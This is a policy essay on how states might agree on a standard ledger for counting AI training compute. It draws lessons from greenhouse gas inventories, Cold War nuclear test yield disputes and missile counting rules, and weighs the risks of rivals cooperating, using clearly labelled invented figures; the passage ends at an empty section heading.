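States that report their greenhouse gas emissions to the United Nations also had to agree on categories and on how to add up unlike things. They divide emissions into sectors such as energy, industry, agriculture and waste, and follow common guidelines from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body.

Countries add up different greenhouse gases by multiplying the tonnes of each by a weight, which reflects how much a tonne of the gas warms the planet over 100 years compared with a tonne of carbon dioxide. The weight for methane was 21 in the first reports under the Kyoto Protocol, later 25, and is 28 under the Paris Agreement. For a country that emits 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and 2 million tonnes of methane, the total is 142, 150 or 156 million tonnes, depending on the weight. Because countries report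 the tonnes of each gas separately, anyone can recalculate old totals with a new weight.

The weights used to convert greenhouse gases to carbon dioxide equivalents rest on physics, but the 100-year period is a choice. Over 20 years, methane's weight would be about 80. No weights for different kinds of training compute have this much scientific support. Reinforcement learning seems to improve a model more per operation than pre-training does, but nobody has a reliable figure for how much more.

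The most useful precedent is how greenhouse gas inventories handle disputed items. States never agreed on whose total should include emissions from fuel for international flights and shipping, so each reports them on a separate line outside its national total. States also give totals both with and without forests and other land use, which can absorb carbon as well as release it. This lets anyone compare the remaining emissions even though the dispute is unresolved.

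The Paris Agreement also separates measuring from limiting. Each country sets its own emissions target, while common rules govern how countries report their emissions.

Outsiders can check a country's emissions inventory against fuel sales, trade statistics and measurements of the atmosphere. Compute counts are harder to check because companies keep most of the inputs secret.

### A ledger with a line for each disputed item

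A joint standard for compute could copy this structure. It would define an operation, describe each activity precisely, and have developers record the activities on separate lines of a ledger. Casper and colleagues compare their itemised report to the records companies already file with financial authorities. They expect such filing to make companies more careful and help officials spot problems. A ledger would go further by using the same lines for every country.

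The table splits the invented model's compute into eight lines. The uncertainty ranges are also invented, and each is meant to contain the true value 95% of the time.

| Line | Operations | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7.2 × 10^24 | 5% |
| Reinforcement learning, generating answers | 4 × 10^23 | 10% |
| Reinforcement learning, updating the model | 1.2 × 10^24 | 5% |
| Generating synthetic data, kept | 2 × 10^23 | 20% |
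| Generating synthetic data, rejected | 1.8 × 10^24 | 20% |
| Recomputation | 2.4 × 10^24 | 10% |
| Discarded versions | 3.0 × 10^24 | 30% |
| Training the model that generated the data | 3.6 × 10^25 | 10% |

Each country then calculates its own total:

Total = w₁ × L₁ + w₂ × L₂ + … + w₈ × L₈

L is the number of operations on a line, and w is the weight the country gives that line, usually 1 or 0. Countries can each calculate their own total without asking the developer for another number. A country that counts pre-training and reinforcement learning gets 8.8 × 10^24 operations. One that also counts all the synthetic data gets 1.08 × 10^25. A third might give half weight to rejected samples as a compromise and get 9.9 × 10^24.

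Within each line, the developer would also record how many operations it performed at each precision. If pre-training used 6.0 × 10^24 operations at 8 bits and 1.2 × 10^24 at 16 bits, a country that counts all operations equally would get a total of 7.2 × 10^24, while one that weights them by bits, counting an 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit one, would get 4.2 × 10^24.

A few rules would keep the ledger consistent:

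- Every operation appears on exactly one line, so that nobody counts it twice.
- Work that several models share, such as a dataset or a teacher, carries an identifier. A government adding up a company's compute can then include it once.
- Each line names whoever ran the computers, which separates the developer's own work from bought data and downloaded models.
- Each line states how the developer arrived at the number.

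The definitions of the two lines would still cause arguments. A developer in a country that excludes discarded versions would have a reason to report rejected synthetic data on the line for discarded versions. But everyone would need to share the same definitions, and an auditor could compare how developers in different countries apply them.

Erben and colleagues raise a practical objection to this much detail. When several programs share a chip, monitoring software cannot measure how much of the chip's activity belongs to each. To measure them separately, a developer might have to run the programs on different machines, which can slow the work down. They therefore advise against definitions that exclude particular techniques. A ledger could avoid most of the problem if developers calculated each line from the model and its data, and used chip time only to check the total.

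Casper and colleagues also warn that detailed accounts can put sensitive information at risk. The reinforcement learning lines alone would reveal a lot about a company's methods to a competitor. A developer could publish one total and give the lines only to its own regulator, but this would not satisfy a rival government that wants to check them.

### Uncertainty line by line

The European Commission's flat 30% margin leaves open whether the invented model, at 1.08 × 10^25 operations, is above the EU threshold.

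Metrologists would instead ask for an uncertainty budget, which lists every source of error and shows how the errors combine. If errors in different lines are unrelated, some will be too high and others too low, so they partly cancel. The combined uncertainty is then:

U = √(U₁² + U₂² + … + Uₙ²)

This gives about 5 × 10^23 for the five lines that make up the Commission's total. The total is therefore between about 1.03 × 10^25 and 1.13 × 10^25, so the model is above the threshold.

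The result depends on the errors being unrelated. If the developer used the same doubtful utilisation figure for every line, all five could be too high or all too low, and the uncertainties would add up to 8.6 × 10^23. The range would then start at 9.94 × 10^24, just below the threshold. A standard would therefore have to require developers to state which lines share an assumption, as well as how uncertain each one is. It could also set a target uncertainty, such as 10% for any model within a factor of two of a threshold, and allow rougher estimates for the rest.

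### Reference runs and comparison rounds

To test whether institutes apply the rules in the same way, a standard would need an equivalent of the travelling weight, such as a set of small, open training runs with published code, data and operation counts. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes roughly 1.2 × 10^20 operations. One H100 chip at 40% of its peak speed could do this in three and a half days, so even a small institute could afford to take part.

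In most key comparisons, such as those of physical weights, the reference value comes from the participants' own results because nobody knows the true value. But for a training run with public code, anyone can calculate how many operations the model requires. The number the chips perform is less certain, because Erben and colleagues note that drivers, compilers and the chips' own instructions can all affect it. A reference run should therefore come with both figures.

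The table shows how a first round might turn out for a run that needs 1.20 × 10^20 operations, with invented results.

| Institute | Reported operations | Uncertainty | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.23 × 10^20 | 0.06 × 10^20 | +0.03 × 10^20 |
| B | 1.60 × 10^20 | 0.08 × 10^20 | +0.40 × 10^20 |
| C | 0.60 × 10^20 | 0.03 × 10^20 | −0.60 × 10^20 |

Institute A's count agrees with the reference value. Institute B's count is a third too high, the amount full recomputation would add. Institute C seems to have counted each multiply-add as one operation. Neither error would be obvious if the institutes had counted different models.

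The standard would need several runs, because the methods' results differ most for unusual training. A useful set would include one run with a mixture-of-experts model, one with very long texts, one at 4-bit precision and one with reinforcement learning.

A run the size of Llama 3.1 405B is too large to repeat as an exercise, so for large models each institute could instead receive the same records and calculate the ledger without seeing the others' answers. This would also help explain the average 1.4-fold gap between the two estimation methods. If institutes with identical records still disagreed by that much, the rules would be the cause, while agreement would make poor records or incomplete public information the more likely cause.

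### How often to revise it

Measurement bodies can move slowly. According to the BIPM's *Review of the implementation and operation of the CIPM MRA*, the working group finished reviewing the CIPM's arrangement in 2016, and its nine recommendations took until the end of 2018 to carry out, except for a new database that was ready in October 2019. Reasoning models were first developed and became common in a similar period.

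An international body that works by consensus, as the CIPM's joint committee does, may be unable to update a standard as often as Casper and colleagues want. A ledger makes slower revision tolerable. When a new training technique appears, the body can add a line for it without altering the others, and totals built from the old lines stay comparable. Until then, developers could use an "other" line, with a description, for anything that fits nowhere else. A large number on that line would suggest that the standard needed revising.

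### Agreeing on measurement without agreeing on a limit

Proposals for international AI agreements use the same unit for training compute but differ on the threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them. Four leave the threshold open. Of the other four, one would prohibit training above 10^24 operations, one above 10^25 and two above 10^27, a thousandfold range.

States that disagree this much will not soon sign a common limit. They could still agree on what to record, because that commits nobody to a particular threshold or way of weighting the entries. A country that wants no limits can keep the same records as one that wants a ban at 10^24, much as countries with very different climate targets use the same emission categories. Rival governments may not want even this much in common.

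The separate lines also help in applying the limits. The proposal with the 10^24 limit sets another limit of 10^23 for post-training, which nobody can apply to a developer who publishes only a total. In the invented model's ledger, reinforcement learning alone comes to 1.6 × 10^24, so the model would exceed both limits.

A ledger of operations would not cover every proposal, because some of those in the comparison also limit the speed of computing clusters, to 10^19 or 10^20 operations per second. To compare those limits, states would need a separate agreement on how to rate chips, including which numerical precision to use.

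### Standards already in progress

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has called for NIST and two international standards bodies, ISO and IEEE, to develop a compute accounting standard with companies that already track their own compute use. The call does not include a draft, so it does not settle any of the disputed items.

CSET's reasons for a standard are as much commercial as regulatory. A company that rents chips from Amazon, Google and Microsoft has to reconcile three kinds of usage report, whereas it can easily combine accounts from several banks because they follow common accounting principles. Companies might therefore adopt a standard for their own convenience before any treaty or law requires it.

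China has moved further on measuring computing capacity. Tang (2026) reported in *Advancing AI Metrology Capabilities* that the country's market regulator and planning commission issued a guideline for an AI metrology system in 2026. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) lists GB/T 47514, a Chinese national standard from the same year on metering methods for distributed computing. Another standard, *GB/T 46346-2025* (2025), covers assessing the capability of AI computing centres.

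These standards cover the computing that a centre can supply, not the operations used to train a model. Several companies and institutions have also proposed competing "standard compute units" for buying and selling computing. DataCanvas's unit, for example, is one hour at 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or about 1.1 × 10^18 operations. At that rate, 10^25 operations equal 8.9 million units. But the unit describes capacity, so a developer whose chips run at 40% of their peak speed would have to buy about 22 million. Converting those units directly into training compute would overstate the total by a factor of 2.5.

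MLCommons, an industry consortium, comes closest to providing reference runs. Its MLPerf benchmarks include open training tasks that chipmakers run on their own hardware. The chipmakers compete on how quickly a model reaches a set quality, so the published results are times, but the same tasks could also be used to compare operation counts. ISO and its partner IEC have a joint committee on AI, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, also sets technical standards. Neither the committee nor the ITU seems to have published a rule for counting training compute.

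Governments also have a forum for AI measurement, though so far it works on testing what models can do. In December 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, as the UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The network's first best-practice document is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026).

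The network has also run something close to a comparison round. The Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes a joint exercise, led by Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom, on how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The same institutes could probably organise a round on compute, and the American member is part of NIST, which has long experience of such comparisons. But China is not among the ten members listed in AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). A standard from this network alone would therefore leave out China, the country whose figures the United States most wants to compare with its own.

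### What a standard adds to verification

Existing laws depend on what developers report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds no jurisdiction with an independent technical way to check the figures. A standard would not provide a way to check them, but an inspector needs a standard to know what to check. If a developer declares 8.8 × 10^24 operations and the inspector finds records of 1.08 × 10^25, the developer may have lied or may have left out the compute used to generate synthetic data in good faith. With an agreed ledger, the inspector could check each line to find the discrepancy.

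Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators compare several estimates of the compute used in a training run. Regulators could base these estimates on the model's size, its chip time, the electricity the run consumed, or the records of the company that rented out the chips. They could also infer from the model's test results how much compute it probably needed. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold between estimates as a sign that the developer had broken the rules.

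That test is too loose for a threshold. A developer that used 8 × 10^25 operations could declare 9 × 10^24, just below the EU threshold, and stay within a factor of ten. Regulators have little basis for a stricter test until they know how far honest estimates can diverge, which comparison rounds would measure. If institutes with good records rarely differed by more than 20%, even a twofold gap would deserve an explanation.

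The estimates also need to be independent. A regulator can use electricity data to work out how long chips ran, but still needs a utilisation figure to convert this into operations. If that figure comes from the developer, a false one will distort both estimates in the same way. Records from cloud companies are better evidence, unless the cloud company and the developer belong to the same group. Erben and colleagues add that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so European regulators would often need another government's help. A common format would make the records they received easier to use.

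Verifying an agreement between states may require counting more kinds of computing than a law does. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes "compute accounting", in which an inspector checks how much computing a country's chips did and whether its declared uses explain nearly all of it. The count would then need to include recomputation, failed experiments and even the computing used to answer customers' questions.

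*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that falsely declared recomputation could hide forbidden work. Suppose an inspector establishes that a data centre performed 3.0 × 10^25 operations. The operator declares 2.1 × 10^25 for training a model and 7 × 10^24 for recomputation, leaving 2 × 10^24 unexplained. If the operator never did the recomputation, it had 9 × 10^24 operations available for other work, nearly enough to train a secret model at the EU threshold. The inspector could rerun a small part of the declared training to see whether it needs recomputation. The operator could also limit the connections between groups of chips so that they could not work together on a large training run, however many operations were unaccounted for.

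## Earlier cases of rivals agreeing how to measure

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union repeatedly had to agree on how to measure or count each other's weapons. Their limit on the size of nuclear tests is the closest parallel to a compute threshold, because both sides had to rely on a disputed conversion to apply it.

### A limit of 150 kilotons

President Nixon and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It limited the yield, or explosive energy, of underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) recounts that the head of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. The Americans then raised the figure overnight because the defence secretary insisted on at least 150. Seismic stations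 outside the Soviet Union could have monitored any of these limits, so the choice had little to do with what could be measured.

Both countries defined a kiloton as 10^12 calories, but they were less clear about which energy to count. The yield covers only the energy that a bomb releases promptly, and the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a report for the US Congress, found no generally accepted definition of "prompt". The resulting differences were probably slight.

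A companion treaty of 1976 applied the same limit to civilian explosions, such as those for digging canals, so that neither side could disguise a large weapons test as engineering. Because designers could not predict a bomb's yield exactly, the two governments agreed to tolerate one or two slight, unintended breaches a year.

### Why the same magnitude meant different yields

An underground explosion sends out seismic waves, as an earthquake does. American seismologists measured the first waves to arrive at distant stations and calculated a magnitude from their size. They then used this relationship to find the yield:

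Magnitude = a + b × log(yield) + bias correction

The constants a and b came from explosions of known yield, mainly at the American test site in Nevada. The rock deep under Nevada is hot and absorbs much of a wave's energy, while the older, colder rock under the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, transmits waves well. An explosion of the same yield therefore produced a larger magnitude at Semipalatinsk, and the bias correction was meant to allow for this.

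American scientists had known about the problem since the 1960s. In 1965 the United States set off an 80-kiloton explosion on an Alaskan island, and the Nevada formula estimated its yield at 300 kilotons.

The Office of Technology Assessment put the difference between Nevada and the Soviet sites at 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units, and the table uses the midpoint, 0.35. The US government kept its value of b secret, so the table uses an assumed value of 0.8 for illustration.

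| Bias correction | Apparent yield of a 150-kiloton Soviet test |
|---|---|
| None | About 410 kilotons |
| Half (0.175) | About 250 kilotons |
| Full (0.35) | 150 kilotons |

When the two countries began observing the limit in 1976, the US Air Force reported Soviet tests well above it. President Carter's administration protested in private, and the Soviet government rejected the charge. In 1977 the Air Force's scientific panel accepted that the formula needed correcting, but recommended only about half the correction that the seismic data suggested, because it wanted to be sure of not underestimating Soviet tests. As the table shows, a correction that small makes a legal test near the limit look like a serious violation. From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

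Seismologists outside the government recalculated the yields of the six largest tests at the Kazakh site from 1976 to 1986 with a correction of 0.35. The new estimates ranged from 140 to 176 kilotons and averaged 153, about what one would expect if the Soviet Union was testing up to the limit. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the overall pattern was consistent with compliance. It also found that about as many American tests as Soviet ones appeared to exceed 150 kilotons when the same method was used for both.

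The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* took the opposing view. It called any correction an educated guess at best, and argued that analysts should compare Soviet tests at the same site, since the same geology affected them all. The largest explosions there grew markedly about two years after the treaty was signed. This comparison shows that the tests became larger, but not that they exceeded 150 kilotons. The Soviet Union may have moved its bigger tests there from its Arctic site.

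American officials also misdescribed the random error. They put the uncertainty at a factor of two and told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might really have been 300. Van der Vink and Paine point out that a 300-kiloton test had less than a 1 in 40 chance of being measured at 150 or below. If the errors were independent, the chance of this happening with two such tests was less than 1 in 1,600. A government planning to cheat could not know in advance whether the error would make its test look smaller or larger.

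The treaty required each side to disclose the yields of two tests in every geologically distinct area, which would have let the other calibrate its formula. But the exchange was due only once the treaty was ratified, and the US Senate held back partly because senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests accurately. The two governments exchanged the data in June 1988, 12 years after they began observing the limit.

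### Measuring at each other's test sites

President Reagan's administration wanted to replace seismic estimates with an on-site method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole near the bomb, and the shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads. The speed at which the cable shortens indicates the yield. The administration expected the method to be accurate to within about 30%, but an error of one metre in the distance between the bomb and the cable could change the result by about 50 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that seismic methods would be just as accurate once the Soviet site was calibrated.

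Private scientists installed seismometers in the Soviet Union before the US government did. According to Cochran, who worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, the Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov said in October 1985 that his government would allow foreign seismometers around the Semipalatinsk site. The group signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences in May 1986 and installed three temporary stations.

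The governments followed in December 1987, agreeing that each side would measure one or two explosions of 100 to 150 kilotons at the other's site, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*. They called this the Joint Verification Experiment. In a statement on the day of the first test, published by the Reagan Library (1988), President Reagan said he hoped the experiment would give the Soviet Union the information it needed to accept routine use of CORRTEX.

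Both sides worried that the instruments would reveal more than the yield. In the Nevada Test Site Oral History Project's *Interview with Troy Wade* (2007), Wade, a senior official in the US Department of Energy, describes how close-in measurements could give away a bomb's design. To build trust in the equipment, the negotiators of the 1976 treaty on civilian explosions had already agreed that the visitors would send two complete sets, and that the hosts could take both apart and choose which one the visitors used.

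CORRTEX also needed a perfectly straight hole, which the Soviet drillers said they could not make. Wade did not expect the Soviets to let Americans drill it, but they agreed. The United States flew a drilling rig, its crew and the drilling mud to Kazakhstan in about five of its largest cargo planes. Wade remembers it costing around $12 million.

The first test took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and the second at Semipalatinsk in September. CORRTEX reportedly measured the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit, while the Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismometers had measured 140. Neither government treated the test as a violation, since a method with a 30% error will sometimes give 160 kilotons for a legal explosion. The US government had judged similar readings of Soviet tests in Kazakhstan more harshly.

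The Soviet Union gave the United States the yields of five past tests and of the joint test at Semipalatinsk. The American government refused to publish the yields, although Soviet officials reportedly had no objection, so outside seismologists could not use them to check the government's formula.

The Senate approved the treaty unanimously in September 1990, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation dates its ratification to 11 December, more than 16 years after the signing. The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test seven weeks before ratification, so the agreed method came too late to help police Soviet tests.

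The joint experiment still had value. Participants on both sides traced later cooperation between their weapons laboratories to it, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought personal contact with American physicists mattered more than the measuring procedures.

Van der Vink and Paine take a darker view of the dispute, arguing that American officials who opposed a complete test ban used the measurement problem to delay one. CORRTEX suited this purpose because it works only when the other side announces a test and lets inspectors in, so it cannot detect secret tests. A Pentagon official who had just left office wrote in 1988 that some of his colleagues saw this limitation as an advantage. The argument is persuasive but not disinterested. Paine worked for the Natural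 Resources Defense Council, and van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study, so their account and that study are not independent where they agree.

### Seismologists in Geneva

The Group of Scientific Experts also worked on common measurements without a treaty to verify. It dates from a decision of 22 July 1976 (Conference on Disarmament, 1986). Sweden had proposed the group when governments disagreed about whether anyone could verify a complete nuclear test ban. They asked its members, mostly seismologists from both sides of the Cold War and from neutral countries, to specify how an international monitoring system should work, but not to consider whether to ban tests.

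The group progressed quickly at first on this narrow task. Basham (1977), a Canadian delegate, reported that by the end of its fourth meeting, a year after it was set up, the group had agreed on first drafts of the remaining chapters of its main report. The design combined seismic stations around the world, weather services' existing communications network, and international data centres to process the results.

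The group divided seismic data into two levels. Level I data are a few numbers that a station reads off its recordings, such as when a wave arrived and how large it was. Level II data are the recordings themselves, which other countries can analyze themselves. Level II exchange requires more of a government, and the Soviet Union proposed it only in 1986. States could likewise begin with a compute ledger and leave access to the underlying training logs for later.

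By its third report, in 1984, the group had drafted an operating manual for the data centres and instructions for a worldwide trial, which it ran that year. A second trial in 1991 included the exchange of recordings. The third began full operation on 1 January 1995, while governments were negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. NORSAR (1996), a Norwegian seismic research institute, credits the group with much of the reason that seismology was the most developed of the treaty's four monitoring technologies. (The other three detect radioactivity, low-frequency sound in the air and sound in the ocean.)

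The participating governments did not have to share their military seismic networks, and each decided on its own whether a suspicious event was an explosion.

The group worked for 20 years without bringing about the treaty, which had to wait for the Cold War to end. But the group's work gave negotiators a tested system to build on. The treaty has still not entered into force, but its monitoring network operates and has detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests.

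Hafemeister, a physicist who took part in the ratification of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, concluded that technical issues are much less political during treaty approval if they are raised early. The two test ban cases fit his conclusion. The seismologists in Geneva settled formats before anyone's compliance depended on them. The dispute over the bias correction began after the limit was in place, when every change to the formula also changed who appeared to be violating it.

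### Counting missiles without looking inside

Missile negotiators often avoided measurement by agreeing on a number instead. The first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), signed in 1972 after two and a half years of negotiation, limited launchers (silos and submarine tubes). Each side could count the other's launchers by satellite but could not see how many warheads a missile carried under its nose cone.

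Under SALT II, signed in 1979, once a country had tested a type of missile with several independently aimed warheads, every missile of that type counted as having several, whatever it actually carried. The treaty also came with an agreed list of each side's forces, including 1,398 Soviet launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles and 1,054 American ones. In earlier talks, the Soviet side had largely left it to the Americans to supply figures for both countries.

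The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) followed in 1991, after nine years of intermittent talks. It limited each side to 6,000 warheads, again without counting them one by one. Each missile or bomber counted as a fixed number of warheads, depending on its type. New START, signed in 2010, counted the warheads actually on each missile but kept a fixed number for each bomber.

| Weapon | Warheads counted under START I | Warheads counted under New START |
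|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III missile | 3 | Those actually on the missile |
| Trident II missile | 8 | Those actually on the missile |
| US bomber with up to 20 nuclear cruise missiles | 10 (for the first 150 bombers) | 1 |
| Bomber with nuclear bombs but no long-range cruise missiles | 1 | 1 |

Under START I, a submarine with 24 Trident II missiles counted as carrying 192 warheads. If the US Navy had put only four on each missile, the real number would have been 96. For bombers, both sides deliberately counted fewer warheads than the aircraft could carry, because bombers take hours to reach their targets and are less suited to a surprise attack.

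The fixed numbers made START I much easier to verify. Inspectors only had to confirm that a missile carried no more warheads than its type allowed, and the host could cover the warheads to hide their design. The two sides exchanged data on the numbers, types and locations of their missiles. They also exchanged recordings of the signals that missiles sent back during test flights. Both sides had met the limits by December 2001.

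The drawback was that the total described neither side's arsenal accurately. The two sides could also bargain over the numbers. The Soviet Union had tested the SS-N-18 submarine missile with seven warheads, but START I counted it as carrying three.

The Moscow Treaty of 2002 required the United States and Russia each to reduce their strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200, but it did not define which warheads counted. The United States counted only those it had operationally deployed, not those in storage. Russia did not accept that definition, and the treaty had no inspections of its own to settle the disagreement.

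### Metres and kilograms

Cooperation on ordinary units was far less dramatic. The Russian Empire and the United States were founding members of the Metre Convention, and the Soviet Union later took over Russia's membership. American and Soviet scientists sat on the same committees throughout the Cold War. In 1960 both countries took part in the conference that created the modern metric system and redefined the metre using the wavelength of light from krypton atoms.

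Each country gave up very little by taking part. Americans could keep using feet and pounds, which US law defines in terms of the metre and the kilogram. A more exact metre also did not restrict anyone's weapons. A compute standard would be equally harmless only if no limit depended on it.

### How far the comparison with compute goes

A government that estimates a rival's training compute from chip time needs a conversion factor too. Suppose it learns that a developer used H100 chips for 8 million chip-hours at 16-bit precision. If it assumes the chips ran at 50% of their peak speed, it will estimate 1.4 × 10^25 operations. If they ran at 30%, the true total is 8.5 × 10^24. Under a limit of 10^25, the government could accuse a developer that had complied.

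An inspector who picks a high utilisation figure to be safe would repeat the Air Force panel's mistake. The remedy would be a reference run on the rival's own chips, with inspectors watching, which would serve the same purpose as a calibration explosion. It would be most useful before a limit took effect.

States could also borrow the START approach and assign a fixed number of operations to each hour of use of each type of chip. Assuming 40% of peak speed and 16-bit precision, an H100 would count for 1.4 × 10^18 operations per hour. Inspectors would then not need to see the training software. But a developer that achieved only 20% of peak speed would be counted as performing twice as many operations as it did, while one that trained efficiently at 8 bits could perform twice as many as the rule assumed. Missile types stayed in service for decades, but new chips arrive every year or two and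 better software changes what the old ones can do, so states would have to keep renegotiating the numbers.

The biggest difference is that outsiders can observe a large nuclear test much more easily than a training run. Seismic stations all over the world record a 150-kiloton explosion, so Washington and Moscow argued about the size of tests that both knew had happened. University seismologists could use the same seismic waves to check the US government's accusations. A training run produces no comparable signal. Satellite images and electricity use can reveal a large data centre, but it might be used to train a model, run experiments or answer customers' questions. A rival may not know that a run took place, let alone when it started and ended.

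The errors also differ. A Soviet test director could not control how foreign seismometers would misread an explosion, whereas a developer estimates its own training compute and knows which assumptions lower the figure. The random error that made cheating risky under the test ban therefore gives little protection when the developer supplies the figures.

Finally, the activities that make up a training run have changed within two or three years, whereas the definition of a kiloton and the rock under the Semipalatinsk test site stayed the same between 1974, when the Threshold Test Ban Treaty was signed, and 1990, when it was ratified. If two states also took 16 years to ratify a rule for counting training compute, the rule might be designed for a kind of training that developers no longer used.

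## Whether joint work on counting is low-risk

The argument that rivals can safely write a counting standard together has five premises:

1. The work exposes few secrets.
2. It doesn't make AI more capable.
3. It is useful even if no treaty follows.
4. The rules can be neutral between countries.
5. Training compute is worth measuring.

### Criteria for cooperation between rivals

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) consider joint research more generally in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* They list four risks for a country that takes part:

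- The research could advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere.
- It could help a rival catch up.
- It could expose sensitive information about other strategic technology, such as the country's digital infrastructure.
- It could give a hostile partner an opening, for example to hide a backdoor in shared software.

They then apply these criteria to four areas of work. They judge verification mechanisms (technical ways of confirming claims about AI) and protocols (written procedures and best practices) less challenging than shared infrastructure and model evaluations. Writing a counting standard means agreeing on a protocol, and checking a declared count is verification, so the standard belongs to both of the easier areas.

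The risks depend on how far the joint work goes. The table applies the four criteria to three possible stages.

| Risk | Writing definitions | Comparing counts of small open runs | Exchanging real ledgers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing AI everywhere | Very low | Very low | Low |
| Helping a rival catch up | Low | Low | Moderate, because ledgers show how a leader divides its compute |
| Exposing other secrets | Low if the examples come from published work | Low | High, because totals hint at how many chips a country has |
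| Giving a hostile partner an opening | Rules with deliberate loopholes | Tampered software | False entries |

Bucknall and colleagues compare areas of research with one another, so an area they call "less challenging" could still be risky. They don't assess a counting standard separately. None of the 22 authors lists a Chinese institution, which makes the paper weaker evidence of what Chinese officials would consider risky. Siddiqui also works for the Safe AI Forum, which organises dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists and so has an interest in cooperation.

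### What the work would reveal

States can define an operation or a rollout without disclosing anything about their own models. Bucknall and colleagues point out that protocols mostly contain knowledge that all parties already have. Countries have developed cryptographic standards together through ISO while keeping their own secure systems private. In the early 1960s the United States even shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. The designs were simple enough to explain without compromising any weapon.

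Arguments over unusual cases could still reveal sensitive information. If a delegation argues at length for an exemption for rejected training data, the other side may conclude that the delegation's developers reject a great deal of data. A question about how to count an unfamiliar technique could reveal that the technique exists.

Delegations could reduce this risk by arguing only about published examples, of which there are many, including AlphaGo Zero's search, Nvidia's 4-bit training and DeepSeek's distillation. They could also write broad definitions. For example, a rule that covers every forward pass used to produce or select training data would apply to methods that nobody has disclosed. But two countries may interpret a broad rule differently when a new method appears, and neither would want to explain its own case to the other.

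Real ledgers would reveal much more, even without any description of the training methods. In the invented ledger described earlier, generating answers for reinforcement learning took 4 × 10^23 operations and updating the model took 1.2 × 10^24. That ratio of one to three matches the ratio of operations per token for the two steps, which suggests that the developer trained on every answer once. If it had discarded half the answers, the ratio would have been one to 1.5. The lines for synthetic data show that the developer kept one token in ten.

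Totals can also be used to estimate how many chips a country has, which matters when the United States restricts chip exports to China. Suppose a Chinese developer reports a run of 5 × 10^25 operations. At 40% of an H100's peak speed and 16-bit precision, that takes about 35 million chip-hours, or roughly 16,300 chips for 90 days. American officials could compare this figure with licensed sales to look for smuggled chips. If the Chinese government expected this, it would have a reason to refuse the exchange or understate the total.

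The Open Skies Treaty, which lets its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory, dealt with a similar problem by limiting how much detail their sensors could record. States could limit the detail in a ledger by rounding its entries. If the developer in the earlier example rounded each of the five lines that count under EU rules to the nearest power of ten, the ledger would no longer show the revealing ratio in reinforcement learning. But the total would rise from 1.08 × 10^25 to 1.31 × 10^25, so the ledger would be much less useful near a threshold.

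Bucknall and colleagues note a further risk with inspections, which is that inspectors who certify the amount of compute in a data centre could also learn what hardware and security systems it has. So the claim that joint work on counting exposes little is convincing for definitions and open reference runs but wrong for ledgers and inspections. States can do the safer work without committing to the rest, as the seismologists in Geneva did.

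### Whether better accounting improves AI

Bucknall and colleagues write that developing ways to attest to a training run's compute "likely does not bear on frontier AI capabilities". An attestation confirms something the developer already knows. Evaluations carry more risk, because getting the best performance out of a model may require techniques that also improve it. For example, telling language models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks, and some developers later built this instruction into their products.

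However, companies can learn about efficiency from shared accounting. Suppose a company has 10,000 H100 chips and achieves 20% of their peak speed. In 90 days it can perform about 1.5 × 10^25 operations. If a common reporting format shows that rivals reach 40% with the same chips, the company learns that it could perform 3.1 × 10^25 without buying more chips. That information is most useful to companies that cannot buy enough chips, which are currently mainly Chinese.

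The utilisation figure shows only that an improvement is possible. The company still has to find out how its rivals achieved it. Technical reports from Meta and others also discuss utilisation already. The company would learn even less from a reference run on a single chip, because the hardest part of efficient training is coordinating thousands of chips.

A competitor would gain more from learning how a leading developer divides its compute. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that compute spent on reinforcement learning can improve a reasoning model far more than the same amount spent on pre-training. A competitor who knew the leader's exact split between the two could skip some expensive experiments. This is another reason to keep real ledgers out of the first stage of joint work.

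Counting could also affect capabilities through the rules that use it. Developers near a threshold have a reason to look for ways to get more capability out of each counted operation. The rules probably add little to the incentive developers already have, because operations are expensive. If an H100 costs $2 an hour, as assumed earlier, 10^25 operations cost about $14 million.

### Usefulness without a treaty

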